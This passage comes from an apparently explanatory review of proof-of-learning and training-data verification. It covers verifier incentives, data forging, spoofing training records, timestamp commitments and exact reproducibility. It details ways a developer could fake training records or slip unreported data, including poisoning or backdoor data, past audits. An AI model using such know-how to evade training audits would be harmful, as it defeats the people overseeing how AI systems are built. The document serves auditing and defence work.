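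Verifiers may also simply skip the work. When nearly all provers are honest, a verifier can approve everything without computing anything and almost always be right. Once provers realize this, they can safely cheat. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* addresses this by having the prover hide flagged stages for verifiers to find, and Cao and colleagues adopt the idea. The prover trains most stages with the standard random seed, but trains the few flagged ones with one of two alternative seeds. The prover publishes a hash of the list of flags and reveals the list only after the verifiers have reported.

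When a verifier repeats a flagged stage with the standard seed, the result doesn't match. The verifier then tries one of the two alternative seeds and, if that fails too, reports the other. A correct report earns a bonus, which pays for the extra computation. The scheme needs two kinds of flag because with only one, a verifier could report a flag after any mismatch without checking whether the prover had cheated. A verifier who guesses between two kinds is wrong half the time and pays a penalty larger than the bonus.

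The flags weaken detection somewhat, because a prover can skip a stage and list it as flagged. When the verifier checks that stage, its first two attempts fail and it reports the remaining flag. Half the time this matches the prover's list, so nobody investigates further. Each check of a skipped stage therefore exposes the fraud with probability $\kappa = 1/2$ in the worst case, and the overall probability of detection becomes $1 - (1 - \kappa f)^m$. If a prover skips 10 percent of the stages, 50 checks now expose the fraud 92 percent of the time.

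### Payments and penalties

A prover who skips very little will usually escape, but skipping very little also saves very little. Suppose the customer pays $R$ for the job, honest training costs $C$, and a prover who gets caught loses both the payment and a penalty $P$. Skipping a share $f$ of the work saves $fC$. If every check of a skipped stage exposes it, the expected loss is

$$\big[1 - (1-f)^m\big]\,(R + P)$$

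The bracket is at least $f$, so the loss is at least $f(R+P)$, which exceeds the saving whenever $R + P > C$. An honest prover already needs $R > C$ to make a profit, so cheating on a single job is less profitable than training honestly, even with one check and no penalty.

Cao and colleagues use a stricter standard, because a prover who skips work finishes sooner and can start another job. They compare profit per unit of time and include the rewards for adding blocks to the chain. If honest work is profitable and verifiers check at least two stages, they prove that a penalty of $\gamma$ times the payment is enough to make full honesty the best strategy when

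$$\gamma \ge \frac{(1-\kappa)^m}{1-(1-\kappa)^m}$$

Without flags, $\kappa = 1$ and no penalty is needed. With flags and five checks, the penalty must be at least $1/31$ of the payment (about 3 percent). In the paper's simulation of 1,000 participants, dishonest provers earned almost nothing once verifiers checked more stages, even without a penalty. The simulation used artificial workloads and trained no models, so it tests the incentives but assumes that the checks work.

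This reasoning depends on the prover's gain being proportional to the work skipped. A developer who hides one forbidden stretch of training may gain a fixed amount $G$ however short the stretch is. If the verifier finds it with probability $p$, the expected penalty outweighs the expected gain only when

$$P > \frac{1-p}{p}\,G$$

With 300 checks and a single invalid update, $p$ is about 0.04, so the penalty has to be about 25 times the gain. A penalty that large also endangers honest provers, because they would have to pay it after a false alarm unless the verifier first confirmed the failure another way.

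## Checking that the claimed data was the data used

A prover can do all the work of a training run and still lie about the data. The checkpoints are then genuine, and the update sizes and learning rates look normal, but the list of batches is false. The false list passes the verifier's recomputation if training on those batches from each checkpoint produces weights close to the next checkpoint.

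### Replacing batches after the run

Researchers call this data forging. The idea comes from *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, which deals with requests to delete someone's data. Suppose a person asks a developer to remove their photograph from a model. The surest way to remove its influence is to retrain from scratch without it. A dishonest developer could instead keep the model and edit the record of the original run, replacing every batch that contained the photograph with one that doesn't but changes the weights in almost the same way. If the false batches pass the check, the developer has two valid records for the same model, one with the photograph and one without.

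With plain gradient descent and no hardware noise, a verifier who recomputes a single step from a false batch $B'$ instead of the true batch $B$ misses the recorded checkpoint by

$$\eta\,\big\|\nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}(B) - \nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}(B')\big\|$$

A batch's gradient is an average over its $b$ items. If the forger replaces only one item $x$ with another item $x'$, the miss is therefore

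$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,\big\|\nabla \ell(x) - \nabla \ell(x')\big\|$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single item. Larger batches make forging easier because they dilute the difference, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* also proves. The paper concedes that its attack doesn't necessarily get past every verification scheme. It expects an arms race between better forging and better checking unless some other constraint rules forging out.

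A relative tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because forged batches produce updates of ordinary length, so the verifier still has to detect a small difference between two updates that both look normal.

### Denying that a model used someone's data

A developer who never received a deletion request could also use forged records, to dispute evidence that a model was trained on a particular item. Such evidence can come from a membership inference test, which estimates whether an item was in the training data from the model's behaviour, such as an unusually low loss on that item. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, studied whether a model's owner could dispute a positive result by producing a record of training without the item. They produced these records for a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for two larger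 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They report valid records for at least 98.8 percent of the MNIST items and 87.8 percent of the CIFAR-10 items.

Kong and colleagues counted a record as "valid" if the membership tests they tried gave the same results for the model reconstructed from the false batches as for the original. They also found that the two models' weights were very close, but they didn't compare the distance with hardware noise. So the percentages don't show how many of these records would get past a verifier with a carefully calibrated tolerance.

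The method fails for unusual items because no other data in the set produces a similar gradient. Kong and colleagues prove this for a simple linear classifier with batches of one item. It is therefore easier for an owner to deny using ordinary data than unusual data. The forged dataset is also smaller than the real one, so anyone who knows the real dataset's exact size can reject the record immediately.

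Kong and colleagues argue that the owner only has to show that the model could have come from other data, because this creates reasonable doubt. Reasonable doubt is the standard for criminal trials, but privacy and copyright disputes are mostly civil cases, in which the claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A forged record seems much less useful in those cases, because a court can accept that another dataset could have produced the weights and still find that it probably didn't.

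### Forging errors compared with hardware noise

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the error from forged batches with the error from recomputing the true ones, which earlier work on forging had not done. They trained four networks, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters, on tables, images and text, and saved a checkpoint after every step. They recomputed each step ten times from the true batch and noted the largest error. They then ran the published forging attacks on the same records and measured how far the results from the false batches were from the recorded checkpoints.

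| Number format | Largest honest error, by network | Error with the whole batch replaced | Error with one item replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about $10^{-6}$ or less | at least 10,000 times the honest error | about 10 to nearly 100,000 times (1 item in 2,000) |
| float16, mixed precision | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | at least 10,000 times | varies widely (1 in 100) |
| bfloat16, mixed precision | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ to $6 \times 10^{-4}$ | about 100 times | at its closest, about the same to 10 times (1 in 100) |

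A well-set tolerance therefore distinguishes hardware noise from a batch in which the forger has replaced every item. If the forger replaces only one item, whether the verifier can detect it depends on the item and the stage of training. Forging works best when the model's loss on the item is already low, because the item then contributes little to the gradient, and it works badly early in training. Having many epochs helps the verifier because the forger has to replace the item successfully in every one.

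Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing attacks can't fool an informed verifier. This seems right for the networks they tested. But the conditions they list as favouring the forger (large batches, low-precision arithmetic, generous tolerances and few items to replace) largely match how large language models are trained. They didn't run their bfloat16 tests on their one transformer, the usual architecture for language models. The model may also see each document only once, so the forger needs to succeed only once. And when checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, the tolerance has to cover the noise of all those steps, while replacing one document directly alters only one of them. A check with that tolerance would probably not reliably expose the replacement.

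Setting the tolerance is even harder when the verifier doesn't have the prover's hardware. For one of the small image classifiers, Suliman and colleagues measured errors of about $10^{-8}$ when they recomputed steps on the same GPU, and about $10^{-7}$ between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. A verifier who set the tolerance using only one of these GPUs would reject an honest prover who had used the other. Baluta and colleagues had earlier proposed accepting no error, because the same seeds, software and hardware should give identical results. They proved that the existing attacks can't produce a perfect match. Suliman and colleagues reply that the original hardware is often unavailable.

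Suliman and colleagues also prove that, for fully connected networks and batches of one item, two different items never have the same gradient. For larger batches, there can be infinitely many false batches with exactly the right gradient, but these can contain almost any numbers, whereas a real picture consists of whole numbers from 0 to 255. They conjecture that finding a false batch of legitimate pictures is computationally infeasible, but nobody has proved it.

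### What a proof of training data has to do

Choi and colleagues define the problem more broadly than data forging. In their definition, an honest prover trains on an ordered dataset $D^*$ with settings $M^*$, ends with weights $W^*$ and hands over the checkpoints $J^*$. The verifier's procedure $V$ is a valid proof of training data if it meets two conditions:

$$\Pr[V(D^*, M^*, J^*, W^*) \text{ accepts}] \ge 1 - \delta_1$$

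$$\Pr[V(D, M, J, W^*) \text{ rejects}] \ge 1 - \delta_2 \quad \text{whenever } D \ne D^*$$

Here $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are small error probabilities. The second condition must hold for every false account $(D, M, J)$ that a forger could feasibly compute.

No practical check fully meets this definition, because a dataset counts as false even if it differs from the real one by a single item. Choi and colleagues accept that a verifier who does much less work than the prover will almost certainly miss such small differences, and they concentrate on false accounts that get a substantial share of the data wrong. They list known kinds of fraud and show how their procedure deals with each, but they don't prove that it works against every forger.

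### Letting the data determine its own order

Data forging depends on the prover being able to choose which items go into which batch. Choi and colleagues remove this choice by computing the random seed of the run from the dataset itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

$H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the items in the dataset, $\circ$ joins strings, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the prover picks, so that it can train several times on the same data. Public random-number generators turn $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the items. The prover leaves the last items in this order out of training and uses them as a validation set. The verifier can repeat all of this from the hashes alone.

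Suppose a developer wants to claim, after the run, that one photograph was never in the dataset. Removing it changes the hash, which changes the seed and so puts all the remaining items in a new order. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, which has 18 stretches between checkpoints, only about one item in 18 would land in its original stretch by chance. Nearly every batch in the false account would be wrong, so the developer can no longer replace just a few. Trying all 4.3 billion values of $s_{\text{rand}}$ wouldn't help, since each one gives another unrelated order.

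The seed also stops a forger from designing data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction. The forger would have to know what the weights will be when training reaches that data, but any change to the data changes when training reaches it. Choi and colleagues argue that this defence works but didn't test it in their experiments.

The rule requires the prover to have the whole dataset before training starts. If data arrives in large portions, the prover can compute a new seed for each portion. But the rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning, a common stage of language model training, because the model generates much of its data during training.

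### Testing for data the model has just seen

The seed fixes the order in which the prover should have used the data. To test whether it did, without recomputing every update, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a network briefly overfits to recent data. For an item $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they define

$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

This is the average loss on the validation set $D_v$ minus the loss on the item. If $M$ is high, the model does better on this item than on comparable items that it hasn't seen. On average, $M$ peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on an item and then slowly declines. The clearest signal is therefore the change from one checkpoint to the next:

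$$\Delta M(d, W_i) = M(d, W_i) - M(d, W_{i-1})$$

The effect appeared in GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and in the 70-million, 410-million and 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in larger models. It faded towards the end of training in the smallest Pythia model but not in the largest.

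To test the declared order, the verifier samples items that supposedly came just before a checkpoint and counts how many have a $\Delta M$ above the median for the whole dataset. If the order is false, about half should be above it. The probability of getting 600 or more out of 1,000 by chance is around one in ten billion.

A similar count limits how much data the prover can have left out. The verifier looks at the lowest $\Delta M$ values in the validation set, say the lowest tenth ($p = 0.1$), and finds the share $F$ of the declared items that fall in the same range. Items that the prover skipped behave like validation items, so a share $p$ of them should fall there. If the prover skipped a share $q$ of the data, then $F \ge qp$, and so

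$$q \le \frac{F}{p}$$

If 3 percent of the declared items fall in the lowest tenth, the prover skipped at most 30 percent of the declared items. This bound depends on the assumption that the skipped items are a random sample. A prover who leaves out one kind of data, such as examples of safe behaviour, breaks this assumption, so a verifier who cares about those examples should test them separately.

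These tests take little computation because they only compute losses. The verifier computes about four losses for each item in a 1 percent sample, and each loss takes roughly a third as much computation as training on the item. This comes to $4 \times 0.01 / 3$, or 1.3 percent of the computation used for training. The verifier can therefore test every stretch of the run and recompute only the suspicious ones and a few chosen at random. When it recomputes a stretch, it uses a relative tolerance, dividing the error by the average length of the recorded and recomputed updates.

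Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a related effect in larger models. To tell whether a model was built from another developer's, they tested whether it did better on items that came late in the original training run. The p-value was about $10^{-8}$ or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. So traces of the data order survive to the end of training and through later fine-tuning. The p-values are exact if the developer shuffled the data, which Choi and colleagues' seed ensures. However, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested for a trend across the whole run and didn't check individual stretches.

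### Which frauds the tests caught

Choi and colleagues tried four kinds of fraud on GPT-2.

| Fraud | What they tried | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs | Switching to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no trace of the data from before the switch |
| Invented checkpoints | Filling the gap between a partly trained model and a finished one | No overfitting to the declared data, although the validation loss looked normal |
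| Omitted data | Skipping 5, 50 or 95 percent of the data | A higher upper bound on the omitted share |
| Added data | Adding 50 percent more text of the same kind, or 5 percent more in the form of program code, to one stretch | An unusually large update, which recomputation confirmed |

Using only 1 percent of the data, the bound on omitted data could distinguish honest stretches of training from those missing as little as 5 percent of their data. Because it is an upper bound, a high value doesn't prove fraud, and the verifier has to recompute the stretch to be sure.

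The checks are weakest against data that the prover adds without reporting it. The overfitting test did not detect even 50 percent more text, because the verifier can't test the model on items it doesn't know about. The verifier therefore has to rely on the size of the update. If the prover adds a little data to every stretch, all the updates grow and none looks unusual, but recomputing a few random stretches should then expose the fraud. A prover could still escape detection by adding a modest amount of data to only a few stretches. That can be a lot of text, since each stretch of the GPT-2 run contains about 490 million tokens, and the 5 percent of program code in the experiment was about 25 million tokens.

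Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors (rare inputs that trigger forbidden behaviour), since both may need only a little data. A prover might also shrink a suspicious update by training for a while at a lower learning rate than declared, or make small direct changes to the weights. Combinations of frauds might get past tests that catch each one alone.

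### Searching the declared data for a passage

Liu and Sharma also report that the overfitting test doesn't reliably detect added data. In their experiments, their own program repeated about 1 percent of the training steps and almost always detected data that had been added, omitted or substituted in amounts that earlier researchers considered enough to poison a model.

However, they spread the changes evenly over the run, which favours a verifier who checks at random. If the verifier checks 1 percent of steps, a prover who cheats in 300 steps gets caught 95 percent of the time, but one who puts all the forbidden data into ten steps gets caught only 10 percent of the time. Liu and Sharma cite research finding that poisoning takes a nearly constant number of documents regardless of model size, so a few steps might be enough to poison even a large model.

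Their program also lets an outsider search for a particular passage. It hashes every run of $L$ consecutive tokens in a batch. To check whether a test question was in the training data, the outsider hashes the question in the same way and looks for a match. If there is none, the question wasn't in the recorded data in that exact form. A reworded version would have different hashes, so the search can't show that the model never saw the content.

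They also limit the length of the training program. Otherwise a developer could hide the forbidden data in the code, where the hashes of the batches wouldn't cover it.

### What a commitment to the dataset covers

A prover who publishes a hash of the dataset before training can't later swap in another dataset or describe the data differently to two auditors. In *OVIG*, the published task also fixes the batch schedule, so the provider can't rearrange the data afterwards. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer commits to the examples in advance and draws batches from a shared seed, so the verifier can work out which examples belong in each step. The scheme can also use zero-knowledge proofs to keep the choice of examples hidden.

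None of this shows that the prover trained on the committed data. A prover who plans the fraud before training can commit to a clean dataset, compute the seed from it, follow the resulting order, and secretly mix in other data, and every hash will still be correct. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a ledger of dataset hashes, batches and checkpoint hashes, states that its checks don't show that anyone carried out the training correctly. To find the secret data, the verifier still has to recompute the steps in which the prover used it.

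Even correct commitments to the batches wouldn't prove that a developer had honored a deletion request. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a cryptographic scheme for proving that a developer has removed data, treats forging as a separate threat. A developer who controls the batches can keep the deleted data's influence in the model without using that data again if the remaining data can produce nearly the same gradients. Choi and colleagues' seed rule would make this much harder, since the developer would have to restart from new random weights with the data in a new order. The retrained model should then end up about as far from the old one as two independent runs do, so if the weights have hardly changed, the developer didn't retrain.

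A commitment also doesn't show what happened to the data before the prover hashed it. The prover could have paraphrased copyrighted books, changed labels, planted poisoned examples or removed the names of the sources. It could also have filled the dataset with text generated by another model trained on forbidden material. The hash and the recomputed updates would still be correct, because the prover did train on the altered data.

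*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also has the trainer commit to a list of the data sources, hashes of the preprocessing code and the rules for which data is eligible. A verifier who can get the original files could run the same code on them and compare the results with the committed dataset. This works only if the source still has the files, or published its own hash of them before the trainer collected them. For text scraped from web pages that have since changed, the verifier may have nothing to compare the dataset with, and would then have to judge it by reading it.

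## Showing that the record came before the finished model

Commitments and a good tolerance help against records that misstate what happened, but not against a thief who finds a real training path to the stolen weights. Suppose someone steals a company's finished ResNet-20 and finds random starting weights and a series of batches from which gradient descent reaches exactly the finished weights. The path isn't the company's, but every update on it is valid. A verifier who recomputes the whole record with a perfect tolerance will accept it, and will then have two valid records for one model.

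Jia and colleagues call this stochastic spoofing. It matters only if it takes less computation than training. Unlike the company when it trained the model, the thief knows where the path has to end, and that might provide a shortcut.

### Running training backwards

One way to use the finished weights is to start from them and undo the training step by step. Given the weights $W_t$, the thief looks for earlier weights $W_{t-1}$ that satisfy

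$$W_{t-1} - W_t - \eta\,\nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}(W_{t-1}) = 0$$

The trainer computes each gradient at weights it already has, but a thief working backwards needs the gradient at $W_{t-1}$, the weights it is trying to find. No known formula gives these weights for a deep network, so the thief has to guess $W_{t-1}$, compute the gradient there, check how far the left-hand side is from zero and improve the guess. The thief may use any batches, since its path doesn't have to match the owner's.

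Each guess requires computing a gradient, so a backward step of this kind takes at least as much computation as a forward one. Jia and colleagues only conjecture that the same is true of a whole run. In their trials on LeNet-5, going backwards took roughly ten times as many gradient computations as training.

The argument gives a minimum amount of computation per step, so it protects the owner only if the thief needs about as many steps as the owner did. A thief could try to use fewer, longer steps. Jia and colleagues have only experimental evidence against this, including the LeNet-5 runs in which the reproduction error soon climbed. When they undid 50 training steps of a ResNet-20, the error was 0.048 of the reference distance, compared with 0.001 for single steps of honest training. A better root-finding method might reduce the thief's error.

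They also have a theorem about entropy. A forward step adds only the entropy of the hardware noise, $H(z_0)$. For a backward step, they derive

$$H(W_{t-1} \mid W_t) = H(z_0) + H\big(\eta\,\nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{t-1} \mid W_t\big)$$

The second term can't be negative, so the backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one. It has more if several earlier weights could have led to $W_t$. The proof assumes that the noise is independent and identically distributed, and that noise and gradient are independent once $W_t$ is known. Jia and colleagues suspect that real networks have several paths through the same weights, because their repeated backward runs varied widely, but they don't prove it.

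The theorem shows that retracing the owner's own path is infeasible because there are far too many alternatives, but it does not rule out finding a different path. If anything, high backward entropy helps the thief, who needs only one of the many paths that lead to the stolen weights. Against such a thief, the protocol depends on the unproved claim about how much computation a forgery requires.

The backward path also has to end in starting weights that pass the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. In the experiments, neither ResNet's starting weights passed, and for ResNet-50 even the average p-value was below $10^{-12}$. This too is only an experimental result. The models had trained for 50 steps, not 78,000, and the search did not aim for random-looking weights, although a real thief would.

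### The cheapness assumption

Fang and colleagues restate the problem without tying it to any one method. Let $F$ be any procedure that takes the dataset $D$ and the finished weights $W_T$ and produces a valid record ending in $W_T$. Let $C$ be the cost of producing a record. The cheapness assumption is that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(F(D, W_T))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{P}}\big[C(\mathcal{P})\big]$$

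where $\mathcal{P}$ stands for a record that honest training produces on its way to $W_T$. On average, then, no procedure that knows the finished weights produces a valid record for less than training costs.

Taken literally, the assumption is false for any single model, because a program that already contains the owner's record could print it with almost no computation. The assumption makes sense only for thieves who start without the record, and for procedures that work on models not known in advance.

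The shape of the loss makes the assumption hard to prove. For some simple models, such as logistic regression, the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and everyone who trains to the end reaches the same weights at the bottom. A thief who honestly trains such a model gets the owner's weights and a genuine record, so the record can't establish who came first. The loss of a deep network is not convex. It has many low points, and many paths lead to each of them. Proving the assumption would require showing that knowing one low point gives no shortcut to any of the valid paths that end there. Fang and colleagues describe this as an open problem in the theory of learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* likewise says that fixing proof-of-learning's weaknesses depends on advances in understanding optimization.

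What Fang and colleagues can prove is more modest. Suppose honest records that end in $W_T$ cost $E$ on average, and a forging procedure always manages it for a fraction $c$ of that. By a standard inequality, the share of honest records that are equally cheap is at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{(1-c)^2 E^2}$$

If the compute used in honest training has a standard deviation of 5 percent and the forger uses half the usual amount, this share is at most 1 percent. The forger's records therefore belong to a small fraction of those that honest training would produce. Finding a record that took so little compute by repeating honest training would take about 110 attempts for a two-in-three chance of success, even if every attempt ended in the right weights.

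Fang and colleagues suggest that a verifier could use the first result to recognize forgers, since forged records would resemble one another more than honest ones do. This seems hard to apply in a dispute, where the verifier sees only one record from each side. The results also only give conditions that a forging procedure that takes little computation would have to meet, and nobody has shown that meeting them is impossible.

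### Attempts to reach a known model

Without a proof, the case that little computation is enough rests on the results of attempts to break it. Fang and colleagues first asked whether a thief could arrive at the stolen weights by training. Independently trained ResNet-20 models end up about 71.5 apart in $\ell_2$ distance (the reference distance), while each model's weights have a length of about 55.5. An all-zero network would therefore be closer to the owner's model than another trained network is. For ResNet-50, the distance was 58.1 and the length 44.6.

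Fang and colleagues add that hardware noise can't explain the gap, because the gap far exceeds the reproduction error. That holds for the error over a few steps, but when Jia and colleagues repeated a whole run with the recorded starting weights and batches, it ended almost that far from the original. So even a thief who knew the starting weights and batches would be unlikely to reach the same final weights by retraining. The distances show that a thief needs the finished weights as a guide, but not how much work a thief who has them can save.

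One of the next experiments tested this for a thief who uses the original training data but chooses the order. A batch's gradient is an average over its items, so Fang and colleagues tested the items one at a time. They took a network from a different random start and, for each item in the training set, measured whether one training step on that item alone moved the network closer to the stolen weights. No item did. The result was the same for a network that had first trained for 200 epochs on labels supplied by the stolen model.

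This is good evidence against reordering, though the step from single items to batches isn't watertight. If $v$ is the difference between the stolen weights and the current ones, a step with gradient $g$ changes the squared distance by

$$2\eta\,\langle v, g\rangle + \eta^2 \|g\|^2$$

The first term is negative when the step heads towards the stolen weights. The second is always positive, and for a single item it can outweigh a small negative first term. Averaging over a batch keeps the average of the first term but shrinks the second, so a batch could in principle move the model closer to the stolen weights even when none of its items would do so alone. A valid path may also move away from its end point for a while before approaching it.

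In another experiment, the thief makes up the data. The weights after a training step depend on the data, so a gradient can guide the search for suitable data. Jia and colleagues had argued that none could, because the distance between two sets of weights doesn't depend on the data, but that holds only for fixed weights. Fang and colleagues searched by gradient descent, alternately adjusting the data to reduce the distance to the stolen model and training the network on the result. On both ResNets the two goals often conflicted, with one loss rising while the other fell, and the network seemed unlikely to get close enough to the stolen one. Letting the thief also tamper with the optimizer's internal state didn't produce a valid record that took little computation either.

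Fang and colleagues conclude that no practical method of this kind exists yet for deep networks, but they warn that their tests aren't comprehensive. The warning matters because Zhang and colleagues published a successful forgery in the same year that Jia and colleagues reported only failures. That attack exploited the tolerance and did not challenge the assumption about computing effort, but it shows that a short list of failures rules out very little. The assumption covers every method, including any that future research on optimizers may produce, while each failure tested only one method, on one or two small networks, with a limited amount of effort.

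Cryptographers rely on unproved assumptions too, such as the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard, but that problem is easy to state exactly and many people have worked on it for decades. Researchers have tried to forge valid training paths in only a few papers, and whether a path counts as valid depends on a tolerance that nobody knows how to set optimally.

### Settling the dispute by date

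An owner can avoid much of this uncertainty by publishing a commitment early. Suppose the owner finishes training on 1 March, publishes a signed and timestamped hash of the training record on 2 March, and releases the weights on 10 March. A thief downloads them and presents a record on 20 March. The thief's record may be flawless and may have taken almost no compute to produce, but it appeared 18 days after the owner's commitment. The verifier needs to know only which commitment is older and whether the older record passes the check, even if there is a way to forge records with little compute.

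Fang and colleagues recommend timestamps because these stop any attack in which a thief presents the owner's exact weights as the end of a later record. They also want the prover to commit to the data for the whole run, so that a forger must construct data for every update, not only for those the verifier picks.

The date settles who trained the model only if the owner commits before anyone else has the weights. If an employee copies the model on 1 March and publishes a hash of the weights that evening, and the company publishes its own hash the next day, the employee has the earlier date. The company then has to argue that the employee never trained the model, which again raises the question of whether the employee could forge a valid record with little computation. Many owners have no early commitment because they released their models without making one.

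Publishing the hash of each checkpoint as training produces it would mostly solve this problem. The publication dates would show that the early checkpoints existed before the finished model, and someone who stole only the finished model couldn't backdate a competing series. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of 7,800 checkpoints take about 250 kilobytes.

A timestamp also shows only that a file existed by a certain date, not that it was new. A developer could train a model in secret, construct a false history for it and then publish the invented checkpoints one by one, as though training were under way. In an audit, there is no rival with an earlier timestamp to expose this. The verifier could require the order of the batches to depend on a public random value released on the day the run supposedly starts. The developer then couldn't have prepared the record before that day, but could still forge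 it afterwards if there is a way to do so with little compute.

Dates are even less useful when the thief changes the model. A few more steps of training produce slightly different weights, and the thief's record may be the first for those exact weights. If the two models' weights are much closer than those from independent runs would be, the verifier can treat the models as related and ask the thief for the earlier model's record, as the chain of records requires. But the thief can also reorder the neurons inside each layer, along with their connections, which moves the weights a long way without changing the network's behaviour. The verifier would then have to match up the neurons before measuring the distance. If the thief trains a new network to imitate the stolen one's answers, there may be no corresponding neurons to match. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that proof-of-learning can't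 connect a model to such an imitation.

*PoLO* (2025) tries to put the evidence of ownership into the weights. It divides the run into stretches and uses a secret key to embed a watermark in selected weights during each one. The checkpoint at the end of each stretch, protected by added noise, is the anchor for the next. Unlike a published date, a watermark can remain in a copied model. However, embedding one requires changing the training, and Jia and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers removed watermarks or made them ineffective.

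### Comparing rival records

When neither date settles the matter, the verifier has to compare the records. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) use the name proof-of-training for all schemes that decide ownership by comparing records. They divide earlier schemes into those that repeat parts of the training, including the original protocol, and those that check only statistics of the checkpoints, so the owner doesn't have to reveal any data. In their view, new attacks keep defeating both kinds because both rely on intuition about what forgeries look like.

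They demonstrated this on a statistical scheme that Yunpeng Liu and colleagues published in 2023. The scheme examines six properties of the series of checkpoints, which the owner is supposed to save every epoch. Chang and colleagues saved them every five epochs, to reduce storage, and gave the thief access to the full training data. An honest record and a forged one then had the same values on five of the six properties. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, was supposed to be smaller for the honest record, but it was 0.021 for the honest record and 0.019 for the forged one.

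Their own defence starts from a theorem. Let $D$ be the training data and $\mathcal{T}$ a stretch of checkpoints from the honest record, and let $D'$ and $\mathcal{T}'$ be the same for a forger who uses real data but a manipulated training algorithm. Then

$$I(D; \mathcal{T}) > I(D'; \mathcal{T}')$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one learns about the data from the checkpoints. In honest training, different data would have produced different checkpoints. A manipulated algorithm heads for the stolen model almost regardless of the data, so its checkpoints contain less information about them. For forgers who invent the data instead, Chang and colleagues argue separately that any data consistent with the checkpoints would look unlike real data.

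The theorem doesn't make it any safer to assume that a thief can't construct a valid path with little computation, because it relies on a version of that assumption. Chang and colleagues assume that no algorithm can reach the stolen model with less computation than honest training unless the model is built into the algorithm, and that finding data for a chosen update takes more computation than computing the update. A thief who could construct a valid path with little computation would violate these assumptions.

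A verifier also can't compute the mutual information directly, because the checkpoints contain too many numbers. Instead, it recovers artificial images from each record, trains new networks on them, and compares the networks' accuracy. The table compares the honest record with the most successful of seven forged records, which were made with four methods. A ratio above 1 means the honest record did better. The smaller sets contain 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100, and the largest contain 500 and 1,000.

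| Dataset and network | Accuracy ratio, smaller set | Accuracy ratio, largest set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simple convolutional network | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100, simple convolutional network | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 1.26 | 1.41 |

The verifier always favored the honest record with the largest sets, but with the smaller sets it would have given all three CIFAR-10 models to the thief. (For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the paper gives the final ratio as 1.30 in one place and 1.16 in another.) The margins tend to grow with the size of the network and the difficulty of the data, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign that the method suits commercial models. Three networks and two datasets of small images are weak evidence for that. A ratio of 1.07, averaged over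 only three newly trained networks, also seems a narrow margin for awarding a valuable model.

In most of the tests, the hardest forgery to detect was one that trains on real data while a hidden part of the program pulls the weights towards the stolen model. Jia and colleagues had dismissed this attack because the thief would have to declare that part of the program. Chang and colleagues object that a prover may hand over a compiled program, which is hard to inspect, and that rebuilding every prover's algorithm from a description would be too much work for the verifier. A court could avoid at least part of the problem by accepting only readable code built on standard libraries.

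The four forging methods mostly came from earlier work, so the experiments don't show how well the defence would work against a thief who designed a record to defeat it. Chang and colleagues leave a strict security proof and an extension to language models to future work. Recovering training data for language models would need different methods and much more computation. The comparison also needs an honest record to choose, so the thief's record is chosen by default if the owner kept none.

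## Making training exactly reproducible, so that no tolerance is needed

Hardware noise is the reason a verifier can't always tell a valid update from a nearly valid one, and engineers can remove it. If the prover's machine and the verifier's machine do the same additions and roundings in the same order, they get identical bits. The verifier can then replace the tolerance with a test for equality:

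$$W'_{t+k} = W_{t+k}$$

It doesn't even need the recorded weights at the end of the stretch. It can hash its own result and compare the two hashes.

### What exact agreement changes

Without noise, the verifier has no tolerance to calibrate. An honest prover passes every check, however many there are, unless a machine malfunctions. Noise also no longer limits the checkpoint interval, because a stretch of 2,000 steps matches as exactly as a single step, although it takes longer to recompute.

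Exact reproducibility stops attacks that depend on a tolerance. One such attack forges a record of thousands of tiny updates that lead to the stolen model, each within the allowed error. With no allowed error, these updates fail the check. An update small enough to be rounded away still passes, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the record never reaches the stolen model. Replacing one item in a batch slightly changes the gradient, which will almost always change at least one bit in the weights and so fail the check.

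Exact reproducibility doesn't stop frauds that don't rely on a tolerance. Random checks will still probably miss a single invalid update, and a prover can still lie about where the run began or what happened to the data before hashing. If someone finds a genuine training path to the stolen weights that takes little computation, recomputing it will also produce an exact match.

### Rounding away the differences between chips

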